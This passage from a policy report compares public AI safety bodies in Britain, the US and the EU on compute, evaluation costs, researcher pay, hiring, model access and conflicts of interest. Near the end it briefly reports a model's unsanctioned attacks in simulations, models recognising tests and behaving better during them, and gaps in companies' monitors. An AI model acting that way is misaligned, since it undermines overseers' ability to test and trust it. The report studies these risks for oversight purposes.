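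Demand may also outgrow the expansion. Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis forecasts demand for AI compute will rise about thirtyfold by 2031, to 1.1 trillion H100-hours a year. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of Britain's current demand for advanced computing. This cannot mean 15 per cent of the 33 to 40 billion hours from which the forecast starts, because Isambard-AI can supply only 48 million. The estimate probably reflects the study's survey, which overrepresented people who already used national machines.

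### What researchers can do with less

A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these are needed to process the token, and the other four to work out how to adjust the parameters. At the same 40 per cent use, each of Isambard-AI's chips would do about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, which gives the following estimates.

| Task | Operations | Chip-hours |
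|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 30 |
| Train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 80 |
| Train a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | 33,000 |
| Train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million |
| Carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 69 million |

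A Gateway award would cover the first two tasks many times over. A university team could fine-tune a large open model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or train dozens of small models to study how an unwanted behaviour arises. The third task would fit within a modest Open Access award. The fourth would need more than three of the largest awards, and the last would need more chip-hours than Isambard-AI can provide in a year.

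Studying the internals of an open model requires memory more than speed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Each of Isambard-AI's AI chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 11 of them could hold the model's weights, and a few more would provide working memory.

Public researchers have enough compute to evaluate models, examine open ones and experiment on small ones. They cannot repeat frontier training, so they cannot run the controlled experiments on capable models that a large public laboratory could. In June 2026 the British government gave £60 million to laboratories at Oxford and University College London for research that depends less on scale. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, linked this choice to Britain's inability to match big technology companies on cash and compute.

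### Why testing is getting dearer

Evaluation has been cheaper than other safety research, but its cost is rising quickly. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an AI agent can use on a task, partly to control costs. In July 2026, AISI warned in *More compute, more capability* that low limits make capable models look weaker than they are.

AISI measured each model's "80 per cent time horizon", the length of task it has an 80 per cent chance of completing, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. On narrow cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of about two hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack until it had at least 30 million tokens.

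Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the upward trend in cyber ability was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher token limit, so a government that ran only tests with low limits would underestimate both the danger and how fast it was growing.

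This does not apply to every subject. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Repeated runs multiply these costs. If a model succeeds in a proportion *p* of *n* independent runs, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

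The margin is widest when the model succeeds half the time. A margin of 10 percentage points then takes about 96 runs, and halving it to 5 points takes four times as many, about 384. If tokens cost $5 per million, a run that used its full allowance would cost $12.50 at the lower limit and $250 at the higher one, so running one task 384 times would cost $4,800 or $96,000.

Evaluators can save money by varying the number of runs per task. By the same formula, a task that a model completes 95 per cent of the time needs only about 18 runs for a 10-point margin, so an evaluator who planned 96 would waste most of them. But evaluators do not know the success rate before they start.

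AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that deals with this by checking results as they arrive. It stops running a task or group of tasks once the estimate is precise enough or further results no longer change the range of uncertainty. For groups, it uses a statistical model that combines results across tasks while allowing for differences between them. If the results stay uncertain, the evaluation continues to its planned end. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, because a single success, for example at building a weapon, could be the most important result of the test.

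In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch tested optstop on an evaluation with 200 questions, each repeated ten times. Depending on the settings, the tool removed between 57 and 97 per cent of the 2,000 planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. The tests used public sets of mathematics, science and writing questions, which are much shorter than a simulated cyber-attack. AISI acknowledges that the tool will save less when evaluators have planned fewer runs. If the same savings applied to cyber tests and each run cost twenty times as much, the total cost would be between 40 per cent lower and about nine times higher than the original.

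### The cost of AI labour

Researchers now also need compute for the AI agents that help them write code and run experiments. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

At that rate, the US centre's budget of about $15 million would cover AI for 25 researchers, leaving nothing for their salaries or other expenses. Covering AISI's 100 or so technical staff would cost $60 million, more than two-thirds of its annual budget.

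OpenAI's real costs are lower, because it does not pay list prices for its own models. Public researchers may also need less AI, especially if they work on theory or interview experts. But when they need as much, they normally have to buy it from the companies, so the same day's work costs a government more than it costs OpenAI.

### Compute as a gift

Companies can reduce this cost by giving model credits. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to the life sciences, will be partners.

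If 100 people each used computing power at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher, £200 million of credits would last them more than four years. The gift probably costs the companies much less than its stated value, since they pay to supply the computing power rather than the list price. The lab may also receive less than £200 million, because the offer is for "up to" that amount.

Apart from any effect on the lab's independence, credits are less useful than cash. The lab cannot use them to pay biologists, equip a laboratory or buy another company's model. Like the Alignment Project's credits, they are better suited to research that uses a model than to research on the model itself. Commercial models also refuse many questions about dangerous pathogens, so the lab may need less restricted versions to use the credits for some of its most important work.

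## Pay and recruitment

A government can rent the same chips as a company at roughly the same price, but it cannot come close to matching what companies pay leading researchers. In October 2023, when it was 18 weeks old, the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." It called persuading leading AI researchers to join the government its hardest challenge so far. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area gave it unexpected help by urging people they knew to join, as its chair, Ian Hogarth, learned on a trip there.

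### Britain's technical allowance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays each technical employee an ordinary civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". Staff receive the allowance with their monthly pay and can spend it as they like, but it does not count towards their pension, to which AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers who could work on controlling AI agents, sets out five levels of pay. The last column is calculated using the pension rate.

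| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

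The allowance saves the government money as well as raising pay. If the whole of a level 7 salary counted towards a pension, AISI would have to contribute about £42,000 a year, nearly twice what it contributes now. A researcher who moves up from level 6 to level 7 gets a pay rise of at least £10,000 but no increase in pension.

The allowance lets AISI pay above the civil service pay bands without the government raising them for everyone. AISI's first adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. One of those posts, leading the analysis of safeguards, had a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290.

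The New York Times reported that by May 2026 staff below the senior leaders could earn at most £145,000. That is 7 per cent more than in the first adverts, and prices probably rose at least as fast. Some staff may have gained less. Pay for the safeguards post started at £105,000, as pay for level 5 does today, but the base salary is now £6,910 higher and the lowest allowance £6,910 lower. If the two posts are at the same grade, ordinary civil service pay rises have improved these researchers' pensions but not their starting pay.

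### The American ceiling

The US centre's adverts include no such allowance, and it works within federal pay scales. In December 2025 NIST (2025) offered an AI research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200. Two months later, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* offered up to $197,200 for a job testing advanced models. That is the ceiling for most ordinary federal salaries, which equals level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior officials (Office of Personnel Management, *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, 2026).

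At the exchange rate The New York Times used, $197,200 is about £147,000, so Britain and the United States have almost the same maximum, though they reached it in quite different ways. Senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026), but that is only 16 per cent above the ordinary ceiling.

A more generous provision, the U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts*, lets NIST appoint up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the Vice President. The centre has to share these places with every other NIST laboratory, and the authority expires in August 2027.

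A bill before the U.S. Congress, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, would raise the number to 30 and extend the authority to the end of 2035. Senator Todd Young introduced it in February 2026, and the legislation tracker Congress.wiki showed no progress by May. Unless Congress passes this or another bill, NIST will soon be unable to make new appointments on these terms. Someone deciding in early 2027 whether to leave a company for the centre would have only a few months to negotiate.

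A separate power, direct-hire authority, speeds up hiring by letting an agency appoint a qualified applicant without scoring and ranking the others or giving preference to veterans. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says OPM has approved it for AI jobs through 2028. The report still describes federal hiring as slow and bureaucratic, and notes that even the highest federal salaries, around $250,000, are a fraction of industry pay.

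The jobs come with conditions that few companies impose. NIST advertised a research post at the centre as a temporary appointment that it could extend for up to four years. The successful applicant would have to take a drug test and file a confidential financial report every year. The post might also have a one-year trial period, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person was in the public interest. Some of these conditions are reasonable for people who handle companies' secrets, but together they remove job security, one of the traditional reasons for accepting a government salary.

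### The gap for one job

The closest match for AISI's research jobs is a London post in Anthropic's Alignment Science team, because AISI's teams study the same subjects. The post involves running experiments on AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and looking for weaknesses in alignment methods. Anthropic offered a salary of £250,000 to £270,000 for it in January 2026. By May the range was £260,000 to £370,000, according to a job site's copy of Anthropic's listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist*. The maximum rose by £100,000 in about four months, compared with £10,000 in about two and a half years at AISI, although Anthropic may have widened its range to include more senior people.

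An AISI researcher at level 7 would therefore earn between 1.8 and 2.6 times as much at Anthropic in salary alone:

- £260,000 ÷ £145,000 ≈ 1.8
- £370,000 ÷ £145,000 ≈ 2.6

A more typical researcher at level 5, earning £115,000, would gain more. Moving to the bottom of Anthropic's range would multiply their salary by 2.3.

These ratios leave out shares, which can be worth several times the salary. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million (about £1.1 million) per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. If the Anthropic post included shares on that scale, total pay would be roughly ten times AISI's maximum. With a fifth as much in shares, it would still be three to four times AISI's maximum. Some OpenAI researchers and engineers have also received one-off bonuses of several million dollars, according to CTech.

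The average is a poor guide to what a particular recruit would get, because a few very large awards can raise it. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell and may lose value, although a stock market listing, which OpenAI was reportedly planning for 2026, would let many employees sell them. The gap is similarly large in the US, where one year's average share award at OpenAI equals more than seven years' pay at the top of the US centre's scale.

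Governments could afford to close part of this gap, though it would be expensive. If AISI's 100 technical staff earn £110,000 on average, raising them all to £260,000 would cost an extra £15 million a year, a little under a quarter of its £66 million budget. The extra £120 million that the Treasury promised in October would cover this for eight years. Matching OpenAI's average share award as well would cost about another £110 million a year, far more than AISI's whole budget.

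The obstacle to higher salaries is partly political. A researcher on £260,000 would probably earn more than the most senior official in the department, and ministers would have to defend that to other civil servants and the public. Ministers have accepted allowances that roughly double base pay, but not ones that would quadruple it.

### What public bodies offer instead

The New York Times found that many people at AISI had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies. Some called their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they saw it as a few years of service and expected to earn more later. Xander Davies, the American who leads the red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

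The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also offer some things that a company cannot. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, it promises early access to several companies' models. A safety researcher at OpenAI would not normally see an unreleased model from Google, and someone who wants to compare how different companies' models misbehave can do so in few other places. AISI also promises freedom from "product pressure", opportunities to publish, and direct influence on government. But the White House's request in September 2026 that companies hold back new models weakened the offer of early access, one of AISI's best arguments to recruits.

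Britain and the US both try to reach people who will not take an ordinary government job. Britain's Taskforce started with part-time academics and staff lent by other employers, and AISI still uses such secondments. The US centre takes guest researchers and works with nonprofits (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). One of its teams also takes part in a fellowship scheme run by the National Academies. These arrangements bring in expertise quickly, but a visitor may have to leave just as a project starts to produce results.

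Location also affects recruitment. AISI announced an office in San Francisco in May 2024, and the US centre has offices there and in Washington. An office in San Francisco lets them recruit people from frontier laboratories who are willing to take a large pay cut but not to move their families. AISI also allows hybrid working and occasional remote work abroad, while the US centre expects staff to work in person.

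### Nationality and security clearance

The two countries differ most in whom they can hire. AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in technical roles and sponsor their visas, but its policy and operations staff have to meet the civil service nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or permanent residence. AISI could therefore bring over an engineer from California but would generally have to reject an American policy analyst who applied from there.

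NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists US citizenship as a requirement for every job at the American centre. The rule makes it easier to clear staff for secret work, but it excludes many of the foreign researchers at American companies and universities. A British or Indian researcher in San Francisco could work on safety at OpenAI, or test its models for AISI in London, but could not join the American government's testing team.

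Security vetting limits AISI's openness in recruitment, because it depends partly on how long someone has lived in Britain. All recruits need a basic check before they start, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. That check and the next level, security clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence. Developed vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten or more.

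These rules fit badly with short tours of duty. An American who joins for two years may become eligible for security clearance at about the time they plan to leave, and will almost never qualify for developed vetting. Like the Alignment Project's grant holders, foreign recruits may therefore have to work without secret evidence about attackers. AISI says not all roles need vetting. It can divide the work between cleared and uncleared staff, but this takes time and leaves the cleared staff with more to do.

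Security clearance can also help with recruitment. Ellie O'Shea, who recruits technology specialists, told The Stack that it makes people more valuable to later employers and so raises their pay. That helps AISI attract staff, but can make them harder to keep two years later.

### How long an appointment takes

A technical applicant to AISI submits a CV and a short statement, takes one or two skills tests, and has two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. AISI has dropped some civil service customs, such as requiring interview answers in a set format. Its process is no longer than that of many technology companies, so any extra delay is more likely to come from vetting, visas or the department's approvals.

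Reorganisations can add to that delay, because a start-up unit can run its own interviews but still relies on its ministry for contracts and other formalities. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband AISI's parent department and create a new one that also covers business and trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. He asked for reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum.

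The US centre's careers page listed six teams on 30 September 2026, none of which was hiring. The centre may have been waiting for the new posts in its 2027 budget request. Low pay cannot explain the hiring freeze, because higher salaries would not help a body that has no vacancies.

Repeated threats to NIST's budget may also put people off. In January 2026 Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman, said an earlier proposal to cut $325 million from NIST would have eliminated about 500 jobs, according to Government Executive (2026). Such proposals, and the White House's removal of the centre's director after four days, give researchers good reason to doubt how long a post there would last.

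### How long people stay

There seems to be no published figure for staff turnover at either body, so the best evidence is total staff numbers and the cases of a few well-known people. AISI's technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and 2026, so it hired much faster than people left, despite the pay gap.

To keep 100 technical staff, a team has to replace about 33 people a year if they stay for three years on average, and 50 if they stay for two. AISI's job board listed eight openings in October 2026, at least four of which only invited expressions of interest. A handful of real vacancies would be consistent with three-year stays if AISI filled each one within a month or two. AISI does not appear to have lost staff on a large scale.

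Departures among senior staff are easier to see. The AI Security Institute (AISI) still listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in June 2026, but its careers page now describes him as its former chief scientist. Jade Leung left full-time work in September. AISI has also been inviting people to express interest in the post of research director. Irving and Leung had both stayed for more than two years, which is a reasonable term. But AISI had recruited its most senior researchers at about the same time, so it was likely to lose several of them close together.

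Some leavers, such as David Krueger and Leung, have gone to places other than companies. Wallich, a former AISI adviser, joined the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit, to run a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers (GovInsider, *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*). But these three people are far too few to show where most leavers go, and junior staff who join a company attract little notice.

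### Do companies get a free training scheme?

A researcher's move to a company can be seen as a waste of public money, because AISI pays for several years of training and experience and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gets the benefit. The company may also learn about its rivals, since an AISI researcher has worked with unreleased models from several of them. Confidentiality rules can stop a former researcher from handing over documents, but the researcher will still remember which methods worked.

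The other view is that people who move carry useful knowledge with them. A former AISI researcher at a frontier laboratory knows what outside testers need and which safeguards tend to fail. Governments have gained even more from movement in the other direction. Leung, Irving and Paul Christiano had all worked at frontier laboratories before joining government, and those laboratories had paid for much of their training. Knowledge can also spread within government. Training that Wallich developed with a colleague at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants.

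Which view is more accurate depends largely on a recruit's career stage. A senior researcher from a company brings more knowledge than they take away, while a new graduate takes away more than they bring, at least for the first year. AISI now advertises posts from £65,000, £20,000 below the lowest salary in its first adverts, so it has probably started to train more people at its own expense.

Even then, AISI in effect pays little more than half the market price for the work. Someone who spends three years at level 7 and could have had the Anthropic job gives up at least £345,000 in salary, before counting shares or pensions. Much more would be wasted if people left after six months, or if a company hired away a whole team in the middle of a project.

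More serious problems arise when someone holds a public role and a company role at once, or expects to join a company soon and treats it leniently. In 2026 the chair of ARIA took a role at Anthropic while keeping the public post, and MPs asked the government about ARIA's governance in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

### If AI does more of the work

AI agents can already write much of the code for an evaluation and run it many times, so a public body might need fewer people to do the same work, which could make the pay gap less of a problem. A team of 30 excellent researchers with good agents might do as much as 100 do today, and AISI could pay 30 people Anthropic's rates within its present budget.

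OpenAI's median researcher uses $600,000 of AI a year at list prices, about three times AISI's top salary of about $195,000. If a government spent that much on AI for each researcher, it would save relatively little by paying them badly. Doubling the top salary would raise the combined cost of $795,000 by only about a quarter.

But the amount of work will probably grow. Companies use AI to speed up their own research, and each new model needs tests that are longer and harder to design. Wallich argues that safety staff at public bodies already aren't growing as fast as the companies' research and development. AISI's failed experiment in July 2026 also showed that agents need close human supervision.

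Some government AI safety work has to stay with people. An AI agent cannot hold a security clearance or negotiate access with a company's lawyers, and ministers will want a person to answer for a warning that a model is dangerous. A public body that relied on agents to test frontier models would also usually be relying on a product of the companies it was testing. Cheaper AI labour is therefore likely to reduce the need for junior programmers first. It is also likely to further raise the value of experienced researchers who can check an agent's results, and the companies pay most for these researchers.

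## How the models compare, and the case for and against start-up units

The table compares the British, American and European bodies with the main grant programmes. The sums are only roughly comparable, because the European figure covers just the contracts for outside tests and the grant figures are totals for several years.

| | Britain's AISI | US centre | EU AI Office | Grant programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
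| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, with no statute of its own | Part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act | ARIA has its own Act of Parliament; AISI and the nonprofit CIFAR run the others |
| Annual money | £66 million | About $15 million | About €3 million for outside tests, plus staff costs | Totals: £59 million (ARIA), £27 million (Alignment Project), C$27 million (Canada) |
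| Technical staff | Over 100 | No published count; total staff under a third of AISI's | About 40 in AI safety | Researchers stay with their own employers |
| Source of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power over models on the market | Released models, open weights and model credits |
| Freedom to publish | Ministers can withhold reports | The Commerce Department and White House can stop reports | The Commission decides, and must protect trade secrets | Researchers mostly decide, within the terms of the grant |
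| Who can remove the head | Ministers | The Commerce Department, or in practice the White House | The Commission | Ministers for ARIA's chair; employers for project leaders |

In all four columns, work on an unreleased model depends largely on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as among the first to make voluntary agreements of this kind. The EU has the strongest legal powers, but they may not apply to a model until it goes on sale.

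Freedom to publish tends to fall as a body gets closer to ministers. A professor with a grant can publish an embarrassing result but cannot put it in front of a prime minister the next day. AISI's directors reached a prime minister that quickly with their letter of November 2026.

The British and American bodies have much the same legal form. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself a directorate of its ministry, and the US centre is an office inside an agency. If AISI has done better, the reason must be its funding, pay, political connections or way of working. Only some of these are part of the start-up design, and their effects are hard to separate with only one prominent example.

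### Do start-up units hire and act faster?

Britain's Taskforce had demonstrations ready within five months of hiring its chair, and AISI reported on Anthropic's Mythos model within a week of the model's announcement. But AISI took nearly seven months to choose grants for its Alignment Project. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government for lower salaries than companies pay.

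Rishi Sunak's backing is a good alternative explanation for the first year, especially as the Taskforce never described a formal exemption from government rules. It explains less of what followed, because AISI roughly tripled its technical staff in the two years after May 2024, mostly under a prime minister from another party. Downing Street was still interested, since Jade Leung advised the Prime Minister while running AISI's technical work, but the special pay allowance did not depend on any one person's support.

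London's pool of AI researchers also helped. Several of the unit's early leaders came from Google DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge, and a government without such institutions nearby would have hired more slowly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that a cluster of firms and think tanks has formed around AISI and the 2023 summit, so the unit may have enlarged the pool it draws on, though some of the organisations they name are older than AISI. The US centre has an office in San Francisco, where the pool is even larger, but it was not hiring in September 2026.

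AISI can test quickly because it employs its testers directly and does not have to build a legal case. Both are also true of the US centre, which seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the company took it offline. The start-up design therefore probably matters more for hiring than for testing.

### Do they give ministers independent expertise?

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that they had said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that "was surprising even to them". He was learning about the danger from the companies building AI, and had few officials who could tell him whether they were right.

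AISI can now give ministers a second opinion. The best evidence of its independence is its unflattering findings about particular models, such as those on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The directors' letter to Andy Burnham is weaker evidence, because many people in the industry agreed with its message, so it does not show whether AISI would contradict the companies. tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* quotes an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. AISI still depends on developers for any account of how they train their best models.

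Expertise does not guarantee influence either, as the American centre's small part in the decisions on Mythos and Fable showed. Transformer finds that AISI has more influence across government, citing its work with the National Cyber Security Centre, its part in shaping regulation, and its leaders' links to Downing Street and the intelligence agencies. Those personal links are a plausible alternative explanation for that influence. A start-up unit makes such links easier to form, because ministers can appoint an outsider and see that person often, but a standards agency could have them too if its political leaders wanted.

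### Do they earn access that other public bodies lack?

AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos when Anthropic announced it. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said this work had made many other countries "extremely interested" in learning from AISI. About ten other countries had similar bodies, so being a national institute was evidently not enough to get access to the model.

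AISI's skill is one likely reason, since Anthropic gained from having good testers attack its safeguards. But AISI also had far more money than most of its counterparts, a head start, and close ties to intelligence agencies that work with American ones. Nobody can tell from a single case how much each contributed.

The release of the next Mythos model is evidence against a special role for public bodies. AISI reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. The nonprofit METR (2026) had ten working days with the model and could see its reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR did this work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. If a company can get the evaluation it wants from a private evaluator, on terms it likes, AISI's reputation may not be enough to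 get it access to the company's models.

### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to AISI itself. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers because it wanted time to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

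Even a short hold can cover the whole time when a pre-deployment test would have been useful. This hold lasted 17 days, or about 12 working days, which is longer than METR's entire period with Mythos 5.1. AISI's defenders can reply that it was still brief, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer American line on international safety work.

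A British law requiring access would help somewhat. The White House made a request, which a company can more easily refuse if it has a legal duty to do the opposite. If Washington issued an order instead, the company would have to break one country's law, and most of its staff and computers are in America. It could also delay its British launch until the conflict ended. The objection is therefore sound, but it applies to any country without its own frontier laboratories, whatever form its testing body takes.

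### A subsidy for the companies?

AISI finds faults in commercial products at public expense, and the companies fix those faults and sell the improved products. A taxpayer might reasonably ask why some of the world's most valuable companies do not pay for this work, especially when AISI sends them detailed findings, many of which it does not publish.

The usual reply is that other people suffer when a safeguard fails. A hospital that avoids a cyber-attack benefits from the test even if it has never bought an AI model. Ministers also get an early warning that they could not get from a company's sales material. These benefits are largest when AISI compares several models or publishes a method that anybody can use, and smallest when it privately repairs one company's product.

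Charging the companies directly would also make AISI financially dependent on them, and Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend on the companies they evaluate. A levy would be safer, because the government could set the amount and AISI would not have to please the companies to get it. Financial regulators already raise money this way from the firms they supervise. AISI costs less in a year than OpenAI spends in a day, so even a levy on a few companies would be a minor expense for them. The current arrangement does subsidise the companies, but Britain could fix that by changing how it pays for the testing, without ending it.

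### Conflicts of interest

Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after becoming chair of the Taskforce, a decision he called "expensive" but right. The New York Times reported in 2026 that the company could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023, a 225-fold increase. New investors would have diluted his share, but even a tenth of that growth would have turned £100,000 into more than £2 million.

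The sale removed the financial interest, but it also shows how much the people who know the industry best can have to give up to enter public service. Governments will lose some good candidates if they require such sales. If they don't, they will have officials who gain when the companies they test do well.

In 2026 Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic, and he intends to stay at ARIA. As the Prime Minister's representative for the 2023 summit, he had explained to MPs the government's access agreements with Anthropic and other companies. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September that the new role "creates a clear conflict of interest". She asked what checks the government had made beforehand, how it would keep commercially valuable information at ARIA from reaching Anthropic, and whether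 some conflicts are too serious to be managed by stepping aside from particular decisions.

Recusal works well when a conflict affects only a few decisions. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, as Onwurah pointed out, so Clifford might have to step aside often. An ARIA chair who also worked for a frontier laboratory could hardly take part in a decision like cancelling the £18 million competition, because that decision rested on a forecast of what companies' models would soon do.

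This kind of conflict is not unique to start-up units, since ARIA is an arm's-length funder. Start-up units are more exposed to it because they recruit so many people from the industry and expect many to return. Governments can reduce the risk by making senior staff sell their shares, publishing their interests and setting a waiting period before they join a company they have tested. Each rule makes recruitment a little harder. Publishing senior leaders' interests would affect recruitment least, but in 2023 Hogarth's department did not plan to do so.

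### Redirection by the next government

Ministers can change a start-up unit's purpose without asking Parliament. Britain's unit went from promoting the use of AI to testing its safety within months, and later changed its name to emphasise security. In the United States, the White House went further, removing the centre's director after four days and restricting its reports.

Some redirection is legitimate, because voters can choose a government with different priorities. AISI has also proved more durable than its legal position suggests. But none of the three prime ministers it has worked under has been hostile to its work, so nobody knows how it would fare under one who was.

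A statute would not stop such a body's research agenda from changing. ARIA has its own Act and still changed the aim of its main AI safety programme. As with the American centre, specific provisions, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish, would protect the body more than legal recognition alone.

### Should public bodies try to match the companies?

Matching the companies could mean having similar access, compute or pay. A government with AISI's budget cannot match their compute, and it could match their salaries, excluding shares, only by spending much more. The case for parity is strongest for access, which requires some staff time from the developer and exposes it to some risk, but costs the government very little.

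Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The attack on Hugging Face began at such a stage. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. A public body that tests only the version about to be released could therefore run every test well and still miss these problems.

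Governments could instead specialise in what companies lack. They have secret intelligence about which attacks hostile states and criminals are planning, so they can test models for the abilities those attackers still need. A company can measure whether its model writes good malicious code, but may not know which kinds of code would be new to a particular group.

Governments can also compare developers with one another. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 led it to estimate that the company's models had recently been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on one index. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its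 rivals do. Someone with similar access to several companies would have a better chance of finding out why the figures differ.

The last advantage is legitimacy. MPs can question a minister about AISI's findings, and AISI can take part in talks between governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could be an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers.

They and tomsmilton both propose that Britain specialise in AI verification. Verification tools would let one country or company check another's claims about how it trains and uses AI, without learning its secrets. The work needs people who understand frontier AI and people who know how a state would try to cheat, and Britain has both in AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. Between 1988 and 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without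 exposing confidential information. It could do the same at data centres.

Tomsmilton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on this research and has about 15 engineers working on it full-time, so a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. The figures are Tomsmilton's own, and Tomsmilton runs a company that develops verification tools and admits to "talking our own book". If the estimate is even roughly right, the proposal is still attractive, because £10 million, less than a sixth of AISI's annual budget, could make Britain the leader in this field but never in training models.

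A specialised body still needs some parity with developers. Its testers can make use of secret knowledge of an attacker's plans only if they can get the best performance out of a model, which takes skilled people and a great deal of computing. The body would also lose its view across developers if they stopped giving it access. A sensible target is therefore narrower than the Taskforce's "same resources". It would include enough compute and skill to test the best models properly, and access close to that of a company's own safety staff, without trying to match companies' other resources.

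### Private evaluators inside the companies

Companies have begun to give this deeper access to private organisations. In October 2026 Anthropic announced employee-like access for six people from METR. Like Anthropic's own risk team, they have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

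Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

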